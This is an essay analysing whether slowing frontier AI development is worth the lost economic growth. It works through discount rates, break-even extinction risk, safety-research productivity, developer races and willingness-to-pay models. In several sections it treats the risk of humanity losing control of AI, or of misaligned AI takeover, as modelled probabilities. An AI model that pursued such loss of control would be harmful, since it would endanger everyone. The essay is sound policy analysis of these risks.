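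Parfit had two objections to using this idea to justify a standard discount rate. First, ties of kinship can't fade at a constant rate forever, since our descendants in 900 years are hardly closer to us than those in 930 years. Second, special ties make no difference when the question is whether to inflict grave harm. Mogensen disputes the second objection with the case of a runaway trolley. Many people would divert it from five strangers towards one, but would think that wrong if the one were their own child.

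Kinship gives us some reason to discount future lives, but it does little to justify risking extinction. A catastrophe would kill our children as well as our distant descendants, and kinship gives us little reason to discount our children's lives.

Another reply is that equal concern for every generation requires too much of the present one. With log utility and no discounting, a lasting 0.1 percent rise in consumption is worth any finite sacrifice today, because it helps infinitely many later people. The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested that people can recognize a duty to treat all generations equally without feeling compelled to sacrifice themselves completely. His view limits what we owe to the future, whether the sacrifice is consuming less now or accepting slower growth for the sake of safety.

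### When extinction is the discount rate

Someone who rejects pure time preference still has a reason to discount, because humanity may not survive to enjoy a later benefit. Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year represents this risk and implies about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be 37 percent.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who learn the world is more dangerous become more impatient and less willing to pay for projects with distant benefits, even projects that would prevent extinction. Births can make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction, so in a model where the population is stable and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, the discount rate equals the extinction risk.

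The paradox has an exception when people believe that a policy will work, because they can then expect a lower risk of extinction and discount the future less. Growiec and Prettner mention pausing the development of dangerous AI as an example. An analyst who includes the danger from AI in the discount rate, and then uses that rate to value the future that a slowdown would save, has assumed that the slowdown fails. The rate should include only the dangers that would remain under a slowdown, such as nuclear war.

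### What a lower rate does to the break-even risk

The next table shows how the discount rate changes the break-even risk when AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent and brings no cures. The first three columns compare adopting AI now with a permanent ban, as in Jones's model. The other three compare adopting AI now with a five-year delay that removes the risk entirely.

| Discount rate | Ban, γ = 1 | Ban, γ = 1.5 | Ban, γ = 2 | Delay, γ = 1 | Delay, γ = 1.5 | Delay, γ = 2 |
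|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 10% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 6% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

For a permanent ban, a lower discount rate gives more weight to survival at γ = 1.5 and 2, but more weight to growth at γ = 1. With log utility (γ = 1), the gap between 2 and 10 percent growth widens for ever, so most of the loss from a ban falls in the distant future. For a delay, a lower rate gives more weight to survival in every column. Each person loses at most 0.4 units a year from the delay, however long growth continues, but at least 6 from extinction.

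Jones lowers the discount rate in the case where AI immediately brings infinite consumption. At γ = 2, reducing the rate from 2 to 0.55 percent lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent.

This happens because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year, so the effective rate is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Deaths leave fewer people to enjoy later years, and births add more. In the low-discounting case, pure time preference minus the birth rate is −0.45 percent. The effective rate is therefore 0.55 percent with a death rate of 1 percent, but only 0.05 percent with a death rate of 0.5 percent.

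At γ = 2, infinite consumption brings 7 units of utility a year. Dividing that by 0.0005 gives a value of 14,000 units for the future with AI for each person alive today, compared with about 1,230 without it. The break-even risk is 1 − 1,230/14,000, or 91 percent.

Most of that gain comes from extra people, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant and the population grows half a percentage point faster every year. After 1,000 years there are about 150 times as many people as there would be otherwise. To show that large risks can be acceptable even without endless population growth, Jones also considers a world in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles and then stops growing. Someone who adds up welfare without discounting would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent to reach that world.

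The 91 percent figure depends on the Earth being able to support twice as many people. If it could support only a fixed number, births would have to fall along with deaths, the effective rate would stay at 0.55 percent, and the break-even risk would go back to 3.1 percent. So before using the higher figure, a reader has to decide whether a larger population is better in itself.

### Lives lost by the second

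Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If computers powered by those stars could run human minds, each second of delay would lose about 10^29 potential lives. If each star supported only 10 billion biological people, the loss would still exceed 10 trillion potential lives a second.

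Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this sounds like an extreme form of the growth argument, in which bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Any realistic delay would last years or decades.

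The argument works only if the future is very long and people settle space. Welfare must also count fully no matter how late it comes or how many people already exist, and people who might never exist must count as much as people alive today.

Bostrom says that the loss from delay would remain huge with some discounting. But even a small constant yearly discount rate, ρ, greatly changes the comparison between speed and safety. If nearly all value comes after settlement, a delay of *D* years multiplies the value of the future by e^(−ρ*D*). Reducing risk by one percentage point then makes up for a delay of only about 0.01/ρ years, which is ten years if ρ is 0.1 percent and six months if it is 2 percent.

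### If the future is shorter

Cowen expects a much shorter future. In a talk at Stanford, he guessed that advanced civilization would last another 600 or 700 years. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen - The Great Reset* (2020), he remembered the figure as 700 or 800 and called it half joking and half serious. His reason was that the chance of a major war, though small in any one year, adds up over centuries, and that nuclear weapons may one day cost $50,000 each. He also doubts that people will settle other star systems, because they are so far away.

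Cowen told Dwarkesh Patel that the case for growth needs a time horizon that is neither too long nor too short. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a seminar, he agrees that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods.

The table compares the loss from a ten-year delay with the loss from one percentage point of extinction risk, both in undiscounted years of life with AI. The comparison assumes that AI improves life immediately and that civilization ends on a fixed date.

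| | Future of 700 years | Future of 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| One point of extinction risk | 7 | 10,000 |
| Ten-year delay, if life before AI counts for nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Ten-year delay, if AI makes life twice as good | 5 | 5 |
| Ten-year delay, if AI brings infinite consumption at γ = 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Over a million years, cutting risk by one percentage point matters at least 1,000 times as much as avoiding a ten-year delay. Over 700 years the two are close, and the delay loses more only if AI makes life more than about 3.3 times as good. Cowen thinks technology could make life perhaps twice as good, so even on his 700-year horizon the reduction in risk is worth the delay. The delay would lose even less if it also postponed the end of civilization, as in Ord's argument about advancing progress.

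The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the very long future for a related reason. *High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the expected future is worth only four centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely adds just one century of value, because the same danger returns in the next, and reducing it by one percentage point adds five years. In this model, a high risk that continues makes any one reduction less valuable, whereas people who think extinction is likely usually conclude that preventing it has astronomical value.

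Thorstad allows an important exception, in which the danger is high now but soon becomes very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is then worth about 16 centuries of human life. (The paper's text has 160 in one place, but its table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only about 40 years.

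Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall weak, since future technology will probably be more powerful and more dangerous than today's. But he deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority manage the other risks. If most of the danger comes from the first few years of superintelligence and a well-controlled AI would then protect people, the exception applies and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a great deal. If people will have to survive one dangerous invention after another, Thorstad's objection is strong. It also weakens the case for distant growth, because if humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries, it can't count on thousands of years of compounding.

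### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody in particular. Bostrom noted in 2003 that, by this standard, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive at the time, a huge disaster but one comparable to world poverty or disease. Speed also matters more on this view, as in his later comparison with heart surgery.

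For income alone, the view gives results close to Jones's. Someone with no pure time preference and an average of 40 years left to live discounts later years at about 2.5 percent a year because they may not live to see them. At γ = 1.5, the break-even risk for a permanent ban is again about 10 percent. For a five-year delay that removes all the risk, it is 1.7 percent. So even people who give no weight to future generations have reason to accept a short delay if it removes a few percentage points of risk, unless they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably.

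A strict person-affecting view also undermines the claim that lost growth harms later generations. Slowing AI would change who has children and when, so after a few generations almost no one alive would have existed without the slowdown. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. A person born in 2150 couldn't complain that the slowdown had made them poorer, because without it they would never have been born.

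Cowen rejects strict person-affecting views. On Conversations with Tyler, he discussed Parfit's example of buried nuclear waste that kills millions of people generations later. If burying the waste also changed who was born, such a view implies that it harmed nobody. Cowen would instead compare the total good in each future, whoever receives it, while respecting human rights. On his view, lost growth in 2150 matters, but extinction is also much worse, because it would prevent everyone after us from living.

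Someone who counts growth for later generations but not the loss of those generations must care how well off future people are but not whether there are any. This view strongly favours the growth argument, but it has the disturbing consequence that a five-year delay can count as a greater loss than killing everyone alive today. With log utility, no discounting and a stable population, the delay means each person loses 0.4 units of utility a year from then on, while someone killed with 40 years left loses about 320 units. The total loss from the delay would therefore be larger after roughly 800 years of continued growth.

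## Estimate how much risk a slowdown removes

The comparisons so far rest on assumptions about how much risk a slowdown removes. In some, a delay removes the danger completely, while in others, research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. The actual reduction depends on what kind of danger AI poses, what people do with the extra time, and whether every developer slows down.

### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

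*State risk* builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of war. *Transition risk* comes from each step to a new level, such as switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody has seen before. Jones's single gamble carries only transition risk, and waiting a year before taking it doesn't by itself improve the odds.

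Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers must take five more steps to reach a permanently safe AI. Each step carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, and each year along the way adds 1 percent. At one step a year, the steps contribute 20 points of transition risk and the years contribute 5 points of state risk. Because a catastrophe can happen only once, the overall probability is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 percent, rather than 25. If a slowdown stretches the five years to ten, the transition risk stays at 20 points but the state risk doubles to 10, so people give up growth and the probability of catastrophe still rises to 26 percent.

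If they take the five extra years at the start and spend them on research that removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the probability falls to 17 percent. The wait helps only if research removes more than 4 percent of the danger a year, because each year of waiting adds 1 point and there are 25 points ahead to reduce.

### The argument that growth makes people safer

If staying at the current level of technology is dangerous, faster growth might be safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner make this case for technology in general. They start with a model in which the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. The total danger is then the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it can't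 raise the total, though it may look reckless to people at the time because it brings dangerous technology sooner.

In this model, stagnation makes a catastrophe certain eventually if any dangerous technology already exists. At Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year, a world that stopped developing would have a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Even going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

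Survival is possible only if the yearly danger eventually falls towards zero. New technology might reduce the danger directly, as vaccines do for plagues. Wealth might also reduce it, because people value survival more as they get richer and will pay more for safety.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the world eventually becomes safer only because people get richer. Every advance makes the world more dangerous, but a government can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. While people are poor, the government gives up nothing and the danger rises. Above a certain income, the sacrifice becomes worthwhile, and it then grows fast enough to bring the danger down. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, and some have described the same pattern for pollution.

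In the paper's simulation, with γ at 1.5 and growth at 2 percent, the danger is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the yearly danger falls by 0.4 percent a year, and consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 because the rest is given up for safety. Growth therefore brings forward a heavily regulated future, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technology.

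The result also requires γ to be above 1. At 1 or below, the danger never falls fast enough and catastrophe is certain. But the argument from compounding is strongest at γ = 1 or below, where lost growth never stops mattering. Anyone who uses both arguments has to assume a γ slightly above 1, which weakens both.

### When faster growth adds to the danger

If each step of a transition carries the same risk at any speed, faster growth doesn't change the total transition risk, and the safest course is to stop for good. If rushing makes the steps more dangerous, slowing down helps. The newest version of the paper, from January 2026, includes both state risk and transition risk. According to a passage that the business site 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), there can then be a growth rate that minimizes total risk, and it is above zero as long as any state risk exists. In the abstract of the December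 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that this rate "may easily be high", and that growth and safety don't conflict below it.

A risk-minimizing growth rate above zero means that permanent stagnation isn't the safest option, but a world already growing faster than that rate would be safer if it slowed down. 2PM therefore goes too far in concluding that people should express caution by steering rather than slowing down.

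Bad policy can also reverse the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a government that strikes the best balance between consumption and safety, though it may care little about the distant future. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then make catastrophe certain when people might otherwise have survived. In the abstract of his original 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner also made an exception for cases where danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns. People may then be unable to avoid a catastrophe.

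### Whether the result applies to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when all technology speeds up or slows down together, whereas a frontier slowdown holds back only AI. They accept that this difference can matter, writing that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. They favour measures against risk when these are well targeted and do little harm to progress in general.

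Barnett would reply that slowing AI slows nearly everything, because AI will eventually drive most growth. But even if a one-year pause in AI stopped all technological progress for a year, it would lower the chance of survival in the simulation by only about 0.07 percentage points. If AI itself carries a 10 percent risk, the pause would make up for this by reducing that risk very slightly. A pause would be harder to justify if other dangers were much greater than 0.1 percent a year, for example because terrorists could soon engineer deadly viruses and only better AI could stop them.

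According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model the best argument that today's danger is temporary. Thorstad objected that it tied danger to consumption, when the worst risks more plausibly come from technology. In the newer model, danger rises with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection.

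A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument for moving faster fails if the danger from AI peaks high enough. If the peak is state risk, which builds up for as long as the dangerous period lasts, its height doesn't matter, because getting through the period faster always means less time in danger. The objection is stronger if the peak is transition risk, where most of the danger lies in launching the first superintelligence. Getting there sooner doesn't reduce that danger, and it leaves less time to prepare.

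### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder modeled this case in 2021, assuming that other dangers could end humanity in any year and that a safe superintelligence would protect people from all of them. In this model, people who care only about survival should keep waiting as long as the chance that the AI is safe grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly extinction risk from other dangers. Suppose that extinction risk is 0.1 percent and research removes a tenth of the AI's remaining risk each year. If the AI's risk is 2 percent, another year of research raises the chance that it is safe from 98 to 98.2 percent, which outweighs the danger of waiting. Once the AI's risk falls to about 1 percent, the gain no longer outweighs that danger, and people should launch.

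With the same rate of research, the threshold was 2.6 percent when waiting delayed an economic boom (at γ = 1.5). It was about 19 percent in Bostrom (2026), where people die of ordinary causes during the wait. A government that fears for its own survival would also launch earlier than humanity as a whole should. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, it should stop waiting once the AI risk falls to about 9 percent.

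People can also learn over time how dangerous a technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adopting a risky technology, people learn by waiting, as they might if the effects of chatbots on children took years to appear. In work by Joshua Gans, people learn by using the technology. If the dangers of AI show up only as developers build and deploy it, people would learn little from a complete halt, and proceeding slowly may be better.

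Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both, and for a company that knows more than its regulator and cares less about harm to others. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company can't go faster than the cap, but it can go more slowly if it privately learns something alarming, which benefits everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better result in the worst case, and that a regulator won't later have reason to abandon this one. The same result holds when the extra time also lets people reduce the harms. But the proof doesn't establish how strict the limit should be for AI, which depends on how dangerous AI is and how quickly people can make it safer.

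### What a year of safety research might buy

Estimates of the danger vary by a factor of 15. The AI Futures Project, in a worked example, puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent if companies go at full speed. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, and Samotsvety's dates from September 2022, before ChatGPT. All of them are judgments, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

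The economist Li Gan collects these estimates and builds a model on the highest. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects people from every later model. The danger at any moment is:

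(state risk + transition risk × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of research adds. The AI Futures Project judges that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause at the start of the period and calculates from it that each month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so a year removes 64 percent. In the earlier examples, a year removed only a tenth, and much of the disagreement about slowing AI could be about which figure is closer to the truth.

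The table shows the chance of catastrophe with the 12-month pause, calculated from Gan's formula using lower estimates of the danger and less productive research.

| Risk at full speed | Research as productive as Gan infers | Half as productive | A tenth as productive | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 76% |
| 25% | 10% | 16% | 23% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
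| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

Suppose γ is 1.5, the risk is 10 percent and AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent. Under Jones's model, with loss of control treated as extinction, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.6 points if AI would also halve the death rate. The pause in the table removes about 6 points if research is as productive as Gan infers, and 0.8 points if it is a tenth as productive. A one-year pause that everyone observes would therefore be worthwhile even on quite pessimistic assumptions about research, though not if research achieves nothing.

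### Learn first, then develop

Gan's main proposal goes further than a simple pause. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops AI at the pace it would have kept without the delay. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half. The other seven eighths go to more safety research.

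Gan wants a regulator to be able to promise that the danger never exceeds about 5 percent a month and that no milestone comes more than a year late. The policy meets both limits if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan infers. The chance of catastrophe under the policy is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the inferred productivity. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as inferred, no policy can meet both limits. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and both minimums stayed the same because the monthly limit shrinks along with the danger.

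Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of their AI services over five years, even though they would get no AI services for the first 30 months. The loss is this small because Gan expects AI to be much more valuable afterwards. Withdrawing existing AI goes well beyond a frontier slowdown, and the estimate doesn't include the rest of the economy.

Other versions sacrifice fewer services. If research is as productive as Gan infers, 7.5 months of learning followed by development with a smaller share for safety leaves an 8 percent risk and loses 4.1 percent of services over five years. Another version is closer to a frontier slowdown. The company pauses development for a year and moves its research chips to safety, while customers keep their usual share. This cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent but breaks the monthly limit.

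Timing matters because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. An early pause adds little state risk, since early AI is still fairly safe. With the usual effort on safety, a pause that starts after about month 16 increases the total risk, because the company keeps a dangerous model for longer when there is little later danger left to reduce. Waiting to start can still help if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a year's pause is around month 9.

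Gan also tests what happens if no one learns anything from research. Limiting the chips for developing AI, so that the 18 months become 30, then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, but a year's pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the company afterwards passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that each step is no riskier when the company hurries. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the accumulated chips could make the pause raise the risk instead.

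### Rivals who don't slow down

All of these figures assume that every leading developer follows the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one would cause a catastrophe with probability 5 percent and the reckless one with probability 15 percent, so the overall risk is 10 percent. If only the careful company pauses for a year, it gets its own risk down to 3 percent, but its chance of being first drops to 10 percent, and the overall risk rises to almost 14 percent. If both companies paused and cut their risks to 3 and 9 percent, the overall risk would fall to 6 percent.

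Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good.

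In the model, giving each company fewer resources, as a policy of making chips scarce would, always delays AGI. But depending on the size of the market, it can make AGI either safer or more dangerous when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

Rivalry also weakens the argument for growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a failure to coordinate could stop richer societies from spending on the safety measures that are supposed to reduce the danger. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly argued that a country afraid of being conquered will pay for dangerous technology however rich it is. If so, growth won't end the danger unless rivals reach some agreement, which would also make a slowdown more effective.

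A leader can slow down alone for a while if it is far enough ahead. Gan's one-year deadline comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate for China was about six months. Starting from a risk of 75 percent, Gan's formula for the simple pause gives a risk of 40 percent with twelve months and 57 percent with six. A leader that expects its rival to be more reckless would have to end its pause even sooner, or persuade the rival to slow down too.

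## Price the risk by willingness to pay

A break-even risk is the most danger that the growth would justify. An alternative is to estimate what share of their consumption people would give up to eliminate the danger. If that share is larger than the share they would lose to a slowdown, the slowdown is worth having. Both methods must give the same answer if they use the same assumptions about γ, discounting and the value of life. But willingness to pay is easier to check against behavior, because people already pay to avoid deaths and disasters.

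### What makes a catastrophe worth averting

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, define willingness to pay as the largest share of consumption that society would sacrifice, now and for ever, to remove a danger. Their catastrophes strike at random, can strike more than once, and permanently lower everyone's consumption each time. If there is only one kind of catastrophe and γ is 2, their formula reduces to:

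willingness to pay = λ × (1/z − 1)/(ρ + g)

Here λ is the yearly chance of the disaster, z is the fraction of consumption that would remain afterward, ρ is pure time preference and g is growth. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would destroy a fifth of consumption, and that ρ and g are both 2 percent. People should then give up 6.25 percent of their consumption to prevent it. If the disaster were twice as likely, they should give up twice as much. If it would instead destroy half of consumption, they should give up 25 percent, which is four times as much for a loss two and a half times as large. Lowering ρ to 1 percent in the first case raises the 6.25 percent to 8.3 percent.

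A higher γ makes a deep fall in consumption hurt more, but it also gives less weight to the future, when people will be richer. In this example, when γ rises from 2 to 4, the willingness to pay to prevent the smaller loss falls from 6.25 to about 4 percent, while the willingness to pay to prevent the larger loss rises from 25 to 50 percent. A high γ is therefore a reason to concentrate on the worst disasters.

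### Why the values don't add up

Suppose each of two catastrophes is certain to halve consumption at some future date. Martin and Pindyck calculate that, at γ = 2, people would give up 40 percent of their consumption to avert either one, but only 60 percent to avert both. Someone who has already given up 40 percent has less left, so giving up each further dollar hurts more.

If averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, averting either one alone looks worthwhile. But once people have paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only a third of their remaining consumption to them, which is less than it would cost, so they should avert one and accept the other.

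Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add but costs multiply. Let *w* be the willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe and τ the share of consumption that averting it costs. The rule first turns both into utility:

B = (1 − *w*)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should avert the set of catastrophes with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. If it will avert catastrophe 1 anyway, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. With log utility, society can judge each catastrophe separately.

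The paper applies the rule to seven dangers, using numbers that Martin and Pindyck call speculative. At γ = 2, the values of averting each danger alone add up to 46 percent of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth only 34 percent. The best policy averts all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At γ = 4, the best policy adds the climate catastrophe, which is rare but severe, and drops bioterrorism and storms.

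For AI, the cost τ is forgone growth. A one-year delay to 10 percent growth, with growth at 2 percent in the meantime, leaves consumption 7.7 percent lower from then on. By itself, the delay is worthwhile if people would give up more than 7.7 percent for the safety it brings. Now suppose the government will also run a programme against a deadly pandemic, which Martin and Pindyck value at 16 percent of consumption at γ = 2. The delay then has to be worth 9 percent. Other dangers therefore raise the bar for slowing AI, but not by much unless people are already making enormous sacrifices to avert them. (A permanent ban doesn't fit the formula, because its cost as a share of consumption keeps growing.)

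### Catastrophes that kill

Lost consumption is a poor measure of the harm of death, so *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) calculates what fall in everyone's consumption would be as bad as a given number of deaths. It sets the value of a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption, near the middle of the usual estimates. A pandemic that killed 5 percent of the population, as the Spanish flu did in some countries, would be as bad as a permanent 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption at γ = 2, or 21 percent at γ = 4. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) puts the willingness to pay to avoid major pandemics at 10 percent or more of annual consumption.

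The method gives strange results for larger death tolls. It treats death as equivalent to living on an eighth of one's present consumption at γ = 2, and on a little over a third at γ = 4. Few people would agree. These results come from putting a value measured on tiny risks into a formula with a high γ.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much society should invest in making it safer. He compares the risk with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in economic activity to limit the deaths. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones doesn't claim 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model he developed with Robert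 Hall and Peter Klenow implied that people would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44 percent of them.

He then calculates that, at $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is between 5 and 10 percent of income a year, or slightly more. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, but safety spending may remove only part of it.

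Jones's equation for the best level of spending takes this into account:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and δ is the risk that remains. V is the value of a person's remaining life. Jones now puts a year's consumption at $56,000, and V is about 180 times that. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

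In the full model, Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that only half of the risk can be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The first row of this table shows the best yearly spending under these assumptions, and each other row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1 percent risk | 15.8% |
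| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent. Even though the model gave no weight to future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the share of runs that justified spending at least 1 percent rose to 86.5 percent.

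These results are too high by the paper's own valuation of life. In the baseline, each person pays 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years, or about $134,000, to reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. This seems to happen because the model measures income over ten-year periods but values life at 180 times a single year's consumption. Correcting this makes life one-tenth as valuable relative to income in the model, so the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. Spending 15.8 percent is then right for a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. For a 1 percent risk, the best amount to spend is zero if spending is as ineffective as Jones assumes.

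Jones's headline finding, that most cases justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP, is also weaker. By a rough calculation, only about a sixth of the runs with risks of up to 2 percent would still justify any spending, and about half of those with risks of up to 10 percent. The finding would hold only if the danger were larger or the spending more effective than Jones assumes.

Safety spending could quite plausibly be more effective than in the baseline, where 1 percent of American GDP, about $290 billion, would eliminate just 0.7 percent of the removable risk. Gan's figures imply that a year of ordinary safety research removes 64 percent of later danger for far less money. Jones's formula also makes the first dollar only slightly more productive than the next, so the optimal amount to spend is either nothing or a great deal. Real safety work probably includes some cheap measures that are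 worth taking even if a programme costing hundreds of billions isn't.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the method that American agencies apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

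With a world population of up to 9 billion, that lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points and saves 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, and still get $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to living Americans, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if only they are counted.

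The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Only about $10 billion of the package would go to AI, and pandemic defences account for most of the rest, so we can infer little about AI in particular from the total. But on the same cautious valuation, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

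Shulman and Thornley are less supportive of policies that demand large sacrifices. They oppose basing government policy on the overwhelming importance of future generations, partly because voters would reject the burdens. Their examples of such burdens include paying researchers to stop working on technologies that pose even very small risks, and regulating so cautiously that people miss out on consumer goods and cures. Their argument could support a slowdown, but only one that today's citizens would be willing to pay for to protect themselves.

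### What removing the whole risk is worth

The table shows willingness to pay in Jones's single-gamble model, meaning the share of consumption people should give up permanently to remove an immediate risk of extinction if survivors will enjoy 10 percent growth. As before, the discount rate is 2 percent and a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

| Risk removed | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
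|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
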